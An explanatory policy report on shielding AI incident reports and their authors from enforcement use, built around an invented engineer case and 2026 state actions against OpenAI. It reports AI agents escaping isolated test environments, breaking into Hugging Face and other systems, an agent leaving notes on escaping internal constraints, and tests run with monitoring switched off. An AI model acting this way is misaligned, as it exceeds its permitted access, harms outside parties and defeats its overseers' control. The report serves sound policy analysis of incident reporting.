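# Protecting AI developers and staff from enforcement use of their incident reports

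## What is an AI incident report, and what would it mean to protect it?

In an AI incident report, a company or person tells an authority, an industry body or a confidential scheme about a harmful or dangerous event involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The event may be a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, someone stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief can use to run it), or an AI system carrying out an attack by itself. Other developers can use the report to avoid the same failure, but authorities can also use it to identify whom to punish.

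*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and health care. It concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People who expect to be fined have little reason to volunteer reports of their own mistakes. Protecting a report therefore means limiting its enforcement use, which is any use of it to investigate, charge, fine, sue, deport or discipline someone. A protection may cover the company, the employee or both.

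Lawmakers do not agree on which events count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act counts mainly events that have already done harm, while the public AI Incident Database also includes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI is at all similar, much of what there is to learn lies in events that nobody has a duty to report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues accept this split and recommend mandatory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Voluntary reporting depends on people's willingness to come forward.

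### An engineer's mistake

In an invented case, an engineer at an AI developer in California holds a temporary work visa sponsored by her employer. She prepares to test an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, in an environment that should have no internet connection. Company rules require her to check the network settings before each test. She is behind schedule, so she skips the check and misses a setting she entered incorrectly. During the test, the agent finds the open connection, breaks into another company's servers and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt. The next morning she writes an honest account of what happened, including the check she skipped.

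That admission is the most useful line in the account because it shows other developers that omitting a single step was enough to let an agent out. It could also end her career or put her in court. The case is invented but plausible. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and California's attorney general has since issued a subpoena (a legally binding demand for evidence), as reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

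### Four kinds of report and their unintended readers

The engineer's account could end up in any of four documents. One is a mandatory report, which *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) defines as a report that regulations require an organisation to make, usually to a government agency. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

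Her employer probably would not have to file a report under the Californian law. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An intrusion that injures nobody and exposes some customer records probably meets none of these criteria, unless the agent deceived its developer while getting out.

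The company could still make a voluntary disclosure to a government, to its competitors or to the public. One channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a March 2025 agreement among member companies to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for listed safety and security purposes. Such an agreement binds the companies but not a prosecutor or a court. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to regulatory penalties or triggers a separate duty to report.

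The engineer could instead write to an outside body herself. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub in the United States for reports from companies and whistleblowers. Her report might be confidential, so that the recipient knows her name but withholds it, or anonymous, so that only she knows it. Anonymity makes follow-up questions hard or impossible, and Wei and Heim found that people still fear being identified even in anonymous systems. Unlike the typical whistleblower, who exposes someone else's wrongdoing, she would be reporting her own.

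Meanwhile the company will conduct an internal review. Dixon and Frase define incident reporting as reporting to independent outsiders, which excludes purely internal records such as entries in a bug tracker. The review still matters because the outside reports draw on it and it is usually the fullest record, with logs, interview notes and names. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation, in which case the outside reports will be less complete too.

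Each document may attract readers its writer did not have in mind. A regulator who receives the mandatory report can open a case based on it. Prosecutors would prefer the engineer's own words to a company's summary, so they would want her confidential report or the notes of her interview. Immigration officials may weigh an admission of unlawful conduct when she applies to extend her visa. Export-control officials, who police the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, may search the technical detail for a transfer that needed a licence. The company whose servers the agent entered may sue, and its lawyers will want the internal review most, since it is the best evidence of what the developer knew and when. Legislators may request any of these documents for a hearing. The employer can discipline her based on its own review and has an obvious reason to find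 out whether she has written to anyone else.

One office can be several of these readers at once. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its product, two months after the state's attorney general began a criminal investigation of the company over a mass shooting (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

### The protective devices, from weakest to strongest

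Lawmakers and agencies have eight main ways to keep a report from such readers. They rank roughly from confidentiality, the weakest, to transactional immunity, the strongest, but the order depends on the reader, because a rule that stops a civil plaintiff may not stop a prosecutor.

**Confidentiality** is a promise not to publish a report, which does not necessarily keep it from prosecutors. Where a statute provides for it, confidentiality also puts the report beyond the reach of public-records requests. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, and CalMatters' digest of the bill lists reports by covered employees under the same exemption. But the attorney general or the state's Office of Emergency Services may share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's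 *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would similarly permit sharing with intelligence agencies and law enforcement, according to Rep. Moran's office. A promise of confidentiality alone also does not defeat a subpoena.

**De-identification** removes the names and details that would show who made a report or whom it concerns. It protects the engineer from a reader who has no other source. It fails when the event is well known or when only a few people could have made the mistake. Both are likely here, because the break-in will probably make the news and colleagues know who set up the test. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, recommends replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. Such broad categories leave out detail,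 so "Configuration error in test environment" would hide the skipped check as well as the engineer's identity.

A **separate recipient** is a body that collects reports but has no power to punish. In American aviation, for example, pilots send certain safety reports to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. For AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, partly because it is not a regulator and companies may therefore trust it more. With a separate recipient, reports no longer go automatically to enforcement officers, but those officers can still ask for them.

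A **memorandum of understanding** (MOU) can fill that gap for as long as everyone honours it. It is a written agreement between agencies, or between an agency and companies or unions, in which an enforcement agency may promise not to request reports or not to act on them. Courts usually cannot enforce it, any party may withdraw, and it does not bind agencies that did not sign. An AI scheme would also have no obvious party to sign for the staff. Aviation regulators run some of their programmes in partnership with labour unions, but Wei and Heim describe unions as virtually non-existent in the AI industry. An MOU is therefore a weak way to build a *firewall*, an arrangement that stops information held by one body from reaching, or being used by, another that enforces the law.

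A **limited-use rule** puts the promise into law. The authority may receive the report but may not use it for listed purposes, such as fining the reporter. The rule protects only against the listed uses. If it only stops one regulator from fining the company, the engineer could still face a criminal charge, and a visa officer could still read the report. Such a rule may also protect only the document, in which case investigators who obtain the server logs on their own can use them.

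The main protection against private litigants is an **evidentiary privilege**, which keeps a document or statement out of court proceedings and out of discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side must hand over relevant material. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery, though the survey measured only stated intentions. A privilege normally covers the communication and not the facts behind it, so the victim's lawyers could still put the engineer under oath and ask whether she ran the check. If the company owns the privilege, it can give it up and hand the review to prosecutors in the hope of leniency for itself.

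**Use immunity** bars prosecutors from using a person's statement against her, and **derivative-use immunity** bars evidence that they found through the statement. American federal law grants both together. When a witness before a court, a grand jury, a federal agency or Congress refuses to answer, relying on her constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, the government may seek an order that grants her immunity, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Witness Immunity* explains. She must then answer, but under the U.S. Code's *Immunity generally* nobody may use her answers, or anything derived from them, against her "in any criminal case", except one for perjury, false statements or disobeying the order.

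Prosecutors can still bring charges based on other evidence. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld the statute but required the government to prove that its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the compelled testimony (quoted in U.S. Department of Justice, *Derivative Use Immunity*). Suppose the victim's security staff had already traced the intrusion to the test server and found that no check had run. Prosecutors could charge the engineer on that evidence. But they could not use evidence of the missing check if they knew to look for it only because she had testified about it.

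An engineer who voluntarily sends in an honest incident report gets no statutory immunity, because nobody has compelled her to speak over her objection. She could negotiate an immunity letter with a prosecutor beforehand, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Informal Immunity Distinguished From Formal Immunity* treats a statement made under such a letter as voluntary and the letter as a contract, so she gets only the protection its terms provide. Even statutory immunity applies only to use in a "criminal case", so it does not cover civil suits, visa decisions or dismissal.

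**Transactional immunity** protects a witness from prosecution for the offence itself. The engineer could not be charged over the break-in even if independent evidence, such as the logs, proved her guilt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transactional Immunity Distinguished* explains that the federal statute does not offer this protection, and according to FindLaw's summary, the Supreme Court held in *Kastigar* that the Constitution does not require it. Even this strongest form of immunity applies only to prosecution, so the victim could still sue the engineer and her employer could still dismiss her.

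A safe harbour limits the penalty rather than the evidence, by promising that someone who meets stated conditions will face a reduced penalty or none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one for AI companies. A firm would qualify by finding a violation through systematic auditing, disclosing it promptly and correcting it, but would lose the protection in certain serious or bad-faith cases. These exclusions resemble the distinction that aviation and medicine call *just culture*, in which managers and regulators treat honest mistakes as matters for learning but still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. The engineer's case is hard to classify this way because she entered the wrong setting by honest mistake but chose to skip the check, as her colleagues perhaps also did under the same deadlines.

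### Protection from the state and protection from the employer

All these devices limit what outsiders, chiefly the state and the courts, may do with a report. Protection from retaliation, which is mostly what whistleblower laws provide, limits what an employer may do to the person who made the report. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, an American bill on AI whistleblowers would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting people for protected disclosures. An employee would need to show only that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against her. AIWI wants the bill to cover threats about immigration status as well. Current bills would also make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, but Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* argues that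 this helps only people who have already spoken, not a researcher who is still weighing the risk of a lawsuit.

None of this prevents prosecution. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No amnesty* provision explicitly lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, bring a case against a whistleblower over her own part in a violation, though the Commission will take her cooperation into account. The engineer could therefore win a retaliation claim and still face charges.

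Conversely, she could have full immunity from prosecution and still lose her job, and the visa that depends on it. Her employer would not need to mention the report. It could say that it dismissed her for skipping the check, which her own account would prove.

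## What have authorities done with the incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026?

State attorneys general have opened civil investigations, most visibly of OpenAI, which California has sued. The cases arose from a breach much like the one in the engineer's story. By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the breach, and no authority appeared to have charged or sued the staff who ran the test.

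### Three accounts of one breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in an isolated environment when agents running on them found a way onto the internet, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes. Over about two and a half days, hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter that fifteen state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). By that date, OpenAI had described the incident in a public post, Hugging Face had published a technical timeline, and people familiar with OpenAI's testing had spoken to Reuters.

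The attorneys general drew on all three accounts. They took the scale of the attack, more than 17,000 separate actions, from Hugging Face, the victim. They quoted the description of the test in OpenAI's post when they told the company to stop running such tests until it could control them. The most damaging claims came from Reuters, whose sources described earlier tests that ran with monitoring systems disconnected and an agent that left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Those claims suggest that the company had warning. The attorneys general would have had the Reuters claims and Hugging Face's account even if OpenAI had published nothing.

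The letter also told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material or risk court sanctions. The list included any internal review of the breach and anything about staff who took part in the events or knew of them. An account like the engineer's, with its admission about the skipped check, would fall under both.

### Alabama's request for names

Alabama, one of the fifteen states, soon followed the letter with a subpoena, which its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued on 20 August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a civil investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws.

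The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests. State lawyers defined the breach as the events described in OpenAI's post and Hugging Face's timeline, and they based three of the requests on OpenAI's own words. For example, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services, and Alabama asked for all material on any such case. It also asked for every document about any other intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no date limit. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* observed that the company's public account had become the basis for the subpoena.

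Two of the requests concern employees. Alabama told OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the breach or in the testing that led to it, and the subpoena defines "identify" to include giving contact details such as an address and a telephone number. Alabama also asked for the name of every employee who had raised a concern or complaint about the safety or security of any model test, again with no limit on date. The engineer who set up the test would be on the first list, and she would also be on the second if she had ever complained that the schedule left no time for checks.

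Investigators would ordinarily want these names because someone who warned the company can testify that it knew of the danger. But to answer, OpenAI would have to find out who had complained and record their names, which an employee who fears retaliation would not want. The Next Web suggests reading the request alongside the August letter, in which the fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. That demand does not limit what Alabama may do with the names. Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* reports that Ashley Taylor, a partner at the law firm, expected Alabama to share OpenAI's responses with other states.

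OpenAI had some grounds to resist. The Next Web noted that none of the sixteen requests mentions Alabama's consumers or residents, and that the subpoena states no penalty for refusing. OpenAI could also withhold privileged documents if it listed them and gave its reasons. The deadline was 14 September. Neither side appears to have published what OpenAI handed over.

OpenAI kept publishing in the meantime. A spokesperson had told CNN that the company would share a technical report with the authorities and make its findings public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. The report came out on 26 August, two days after Alabama announced its subpoena, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation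 the same day and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. California's lawyers later used both figures in court.

In September, after OpenAI's report was public, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is also investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

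### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month, and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In 2025 he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

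The California Attorney General's Office makes two claims against OpenAI in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It argues that OpenAI, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, whose reporting duty may not have covered the breach.

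The state sued two OpenAI entities and a hundred unnamed "Does", a standard way to let it add defendants later. It named no employees, whereas Florida named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in its suit over ChatGPT.

According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for a far higher count, such as one violation for each customer it says OpenAI misled. It also wants court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

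California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws repeatedly on the company's own statements. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state used reports that included OpenAI's disclosures and cited incidents that the company had begun to publish voluntarily after the breach. The state also notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports its argument that the company could have foreseen this one.

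After an agent escaped during a training session on 20 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The state has used even this precaution against the company. It complains that the pause lasted only five days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

### More than 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state could not have got this number from the victim or the press. KPBS reports that it is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Infobae, citing NBC News, puts the number of incidents already public at 27, and Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government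 Agencies* (2026) puts it at 28, about a third of the total in either case.

The figure comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it. In the statements quoted by KPBS and CBS News, OpenAI does not dispute the figure but objects that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

It is much less clear how serious the incidents were. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been near misses that never reached anyone else's systems.

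It is also unclear how far the state compelled the admission. The complaint's introduction does not specify whether OpenAI gave the number in response to a subpoena or offered it in discussions. According to Infobae, OpenAI answered the 30 September subpoena with a 14-page letter about events that were already public, without the documents the state had requested. California accuses the company of stonewalling and says it has received little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

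OpenAI accepts some of the wider case, including that its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. According to KPBS, OpenAI has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

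The remaining claims are allegations that no court has yet tested. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that OpenAI took the activity for part of the test and carried on. It also says that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. California pleads its facts on "information and belief", the usual wording when a plaintiff believes something but does not know it first-hand. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on the Sunday after filing, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

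Here a single office is pursuing both aims that Wei and Heim found hard to combine. California says it needs details of the incidents so that they "can be analyzed and prevented", then uses the number it obtained as evidence that OpenAI is dangerous. A company's lawyers could reasonably expect the state to use further details in the same way, and advise against providing them.

### No confirmed criminal investigation

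No authority appears to have confirmed a criminal investigation of the breach. There could still be one, since Hugging Face reported the breach to the FBI, which does not normally confirm its investigations. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns the mass shooting, not the breach. The Florida Attorney General's Office opened that investigation after reviewing the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

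Alabama and California are both acting under civil law, but prosecutors could still use their evidence in criminal cases. Alabama's subpoena contains no promise to withhold OpenAI's answers from prosecutors, and those answers could include the names of the staff who ran the test.

### The other disclosures

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported such incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has said that its systems hacked into places they should not have.

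Authorities have responded more quietly to Anthropic and Meta. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry also covers Anthropic. But no state appears to have publicly subpoenaed or sued Anthropic or Meta over their incidents, which suggests that disclosure alone is not enough to bring a subpoena.

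OpenAI's case differed in several ways that could explain the harsher response. A well-known victim had gone to the FBI, and the attack had run for days without OpenAI noticing. The company also faced many state lawsuits and investigations over other matters, including its handling of health data and its marketing to minors. These differences make it hard to say how much its openness added to its legal trouble.

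The incident involving Australia reached enforcement by a different route, as part of California's consumer-protection case in San Francisco. According to International Business Times UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. California says that OpenAI and outsiders identified a series of similar intrusions only after July, including some into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

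A company that searches its old logs after a breach may find incidents that nobody else has noticed. Each one helps the company fix its systems but may also add to the case against it. Fear of enforcement could therefore discourage companies from looking for incidents as well as from reporting them.

### Has enforcement deterred reporting?

Some public evidence suggests that Alabama's subpoena has not deterred companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI published its technical report after Alabama announced the subpoena, and later published other incidents voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, as Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports, even though developers could by then see what Alabama had done with OpenAI's post.

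OpenAI published 27 of more than 80 incidents, which suggests that investigations discouraged disclosure. The company had reason to think that each further disclosure would be useful to investigators, since Alabama had already asked about all other intrusions. But it may have published only the incidents that affected outsiders, or may still have been checking the rest. Its narrow answers to California are also ambiguous, because companies under investigation often hand over as little as they can, whatever they think about incident reporting.

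These cases cannot settle the question, mainly because a company that kept a breach secret for fear of prosecution would not appear in the public record. Outsiders do not know how many incidents occurred, so they cannot work out what share the companies reported or whether that share fell after August.

The best-known case is a poor test of willingness to report. Hugging Face had found the intrusion and called the FBI, so OpenAI could not realistically have kept the attack quiet. OpenAI chose when and how fully to explain its part, but a company that alone knows of an incident can choose whether to disclose it at all. The best evidence on deterrence would therefore come from incidents that a company could have kept secret, such as an agent that got out and did no visible damage.

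Other pressures on companies changed at the same time. Reporters were speaking to insiders, customers wanted reassurance, and rivals were making their own disclosures. Any of these could have encouraged a company to publish while the threat of enforcement discouraged it. The California suit is also too recent to have had much effect, and companies may react more to its outcome than to its filing.

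Companies made all of these disclosures, so they offer little evidence of whether employees are still willing to raise concerns. An OpenAI engineer who read Alabama's request for the names of everyone who had raised a concern might have decided not to raise the next one. The first sign would be fewer internal complaints, which only OpenAI could count.

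## What could an employee risk by reporting?

Under current American law, an employee is unlikely to go to prison for an honest incident report, but a foreign employee could lose the right to live in the country. Prosecutors must prove what an employee knew or intended, but an employer can dismiss her and a visa officer can refuse her a visa without proving either.

As of late November 2026, no authority appears to have prosecuted or deported an AI employee because of an incident report. One OpenAI employee was arrested, but over a suspected crime of his own, not a failure of an AI system. In October federal prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged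 Hidden Recording Device* adds that OpenAI found the device, dismissed him and referred the matter to the FBI. No court has convicted him. Immigration cases are harder to rule out, because officials rarely publish their reasons for refusing or revoking a visa.

### Computer crime

The engineer's agent broke into another company's servers, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids people to do. But the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. The engineer meant the agent to stay inside the test environment. In her report, she admits to a wrong setting and a skipped check, which are careless but do not meet the Act's requirement of intent.

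*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests a way round this, using a part of the Act that covers recklessness. It argues that a company could be reckless if it ran a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. But that offence applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage", so prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intended the break-in. They would also have to prove damage, which the Act defines as impairing data or a system, so copying customer records may not qualify.

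The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he compared the breach to the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university and government computers and did much more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Cohen and colleagues cite the case as support for charging AI developers, because the program spread without further direction from him. But Morris designed the worm to enter computers he had no permission to use, and only the damage was accidental, whereas the engineer did not intend her agent to enter anyone's computer. Morris's case more closely matches that of a developer who sends an agent into real systems and then loses control of what it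 does there.

A prosecutor could try to show that the engineer knew more than she admits. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, prosecutors can sometimes prove a guilty state of mind through "willful blindness", meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. If the engineer wrote that she suspected the connection was open and chose not to look, her report would be strong evidence of willful blindness. If she wrote that she was late and skipped a routine check, the report might help her by giving an innocent explanation. Either way, investigators would know to read her old messages.

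Prosecutors could not easily charge her as an accomplice either, since they would have to prove that she wanted the crime to succeed. These limits are predictions because, as Cohen and colleagues note, no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

Even a case against the company could lead investigators to its staff. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", so to convict a developer, prosecutors would have to show that someone there had such intent. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that test with reduced safeguards to record the risk assessment and who approved the decision. The company could use that record to defend itself against a claim of recklessness, but it would also give prosecutors the names of people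 to question.

The government has made these investigations more likely. On 2 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order changes prosecutors' priorities but not what they must prove. The Justice Department could argue that a company "recklessly or knowingly" allowed its system's misconduct, according to a September explainer from the broadcaster CNA.

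The engineer would be in much greater danger if someone had died. State homicide laws can punish recklessness or criminal negligence, so her admission about the check could become central to the case. According to Just Security, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The engineer had a similar job, since the company relied on her for a final safety check.

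Reports of near misses could also expose the managers who receive them to criminal liability. Just Security describes the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. A jury convicted her of offences including involuntary manslaughter. A manager who read several reports of AI agents reaching the internet, and approved the next test unchanged, would struggle to argue that a later death was unforeseeable.

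Legislators could extend this risk to incidents in which nobody dies. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence. Under such a law, the engineer's account of the skipped check could be enough to convict her.

### False statements and obstruction

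A dishonest report is more dangerous to its author than an honest one. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency about something material can be imprisoned for up to five years, even if they were not under oath. If the engineer lied to an FBI agent about having run the check, she would commit a crime, although the break-in itself may not have been one. An honest error of memory is not a crime, but the more accounts she gives, the more chances investigators have to find a contradiction between them or with the server logs.

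Obstruction requires an intent to interfere. A person who falsifies or destroys records to impede a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not started. The engineer could make her position much worse by deleting her first draft when she hears that investigators are coming. She could instead say nothing, and the privilege against self-incrimination may protect her silence.

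In 2022 a jury found Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, guilty of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a felony after hackers took users' data in 2016. He received probation. His is the best-known American conviction of a technology executive over a security incident, and it gives employees who know of it a reason to report incidents, or at least not to help a company hide one.

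### How a report of stolen weights exposes colleagues

If the engineer's company later discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model, a useful incident report must explain who could open the files, how they got permission and where copies were stored. Investigators would use the same account to identify suspects.

A person commits theft of a trade secret only if they intend the secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and intend or know that this will harm the owner. They commit economic espionage only if they knowingly take the secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. A colleague who carelessly left the model weights in an open folder has committed neither crime, but she might still spend months under investigation because the report shows that she had access.

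An investigation can do serious harm without a conviction. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop what it called Chinese economic espionage. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the initiative mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over matters such as undisclosed links to Chinese institutions. Officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. One of them was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

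Colleagues can violate export controls without stealing anything. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, so the rule mainly affects people on temporary visas. A team leader who let a colleague from abroad study controlled technology may have exported it without a licence, even if it never left the building.

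A prosecutor must prove that the team leader acted wilfully, which Just Security describes as knowing the conduct was unlawful and intending to do it anyway. But the Commerce Department, which runs most of these controls, can impose civil fines without proving fault. The incident report would add evidence of what the colleague received and when. It would also put everyone who read it on notice, so a manager who then left the access in place could no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

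The company and the employee may have opposite interests. The Commerce Department treats companies more leniently if they disclose violations voluntarily. For significant violations, its rules call for a full account that identifies the individuals involved. A company could therefore reduce its fine by naming its staff.

It is often unclear which AI technology export controls cover. A January 2025 rule restricted the export of the most advanced models' weights, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. An engineer writing an incident report may not know whether the file transfer she is describing was a violation.

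### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all its customers.

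National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It reviewed a report that it took to be the basis for the directive and concluded that other public models could do the same things. The company also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. If Anthropic is right about the cause, someone's report of a weakness in a model led the government to cut off foreign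 employees whom nobody had accused of anything. This account rests on Anthropic's inference, and the company had an interest in describing the weakness as minor.

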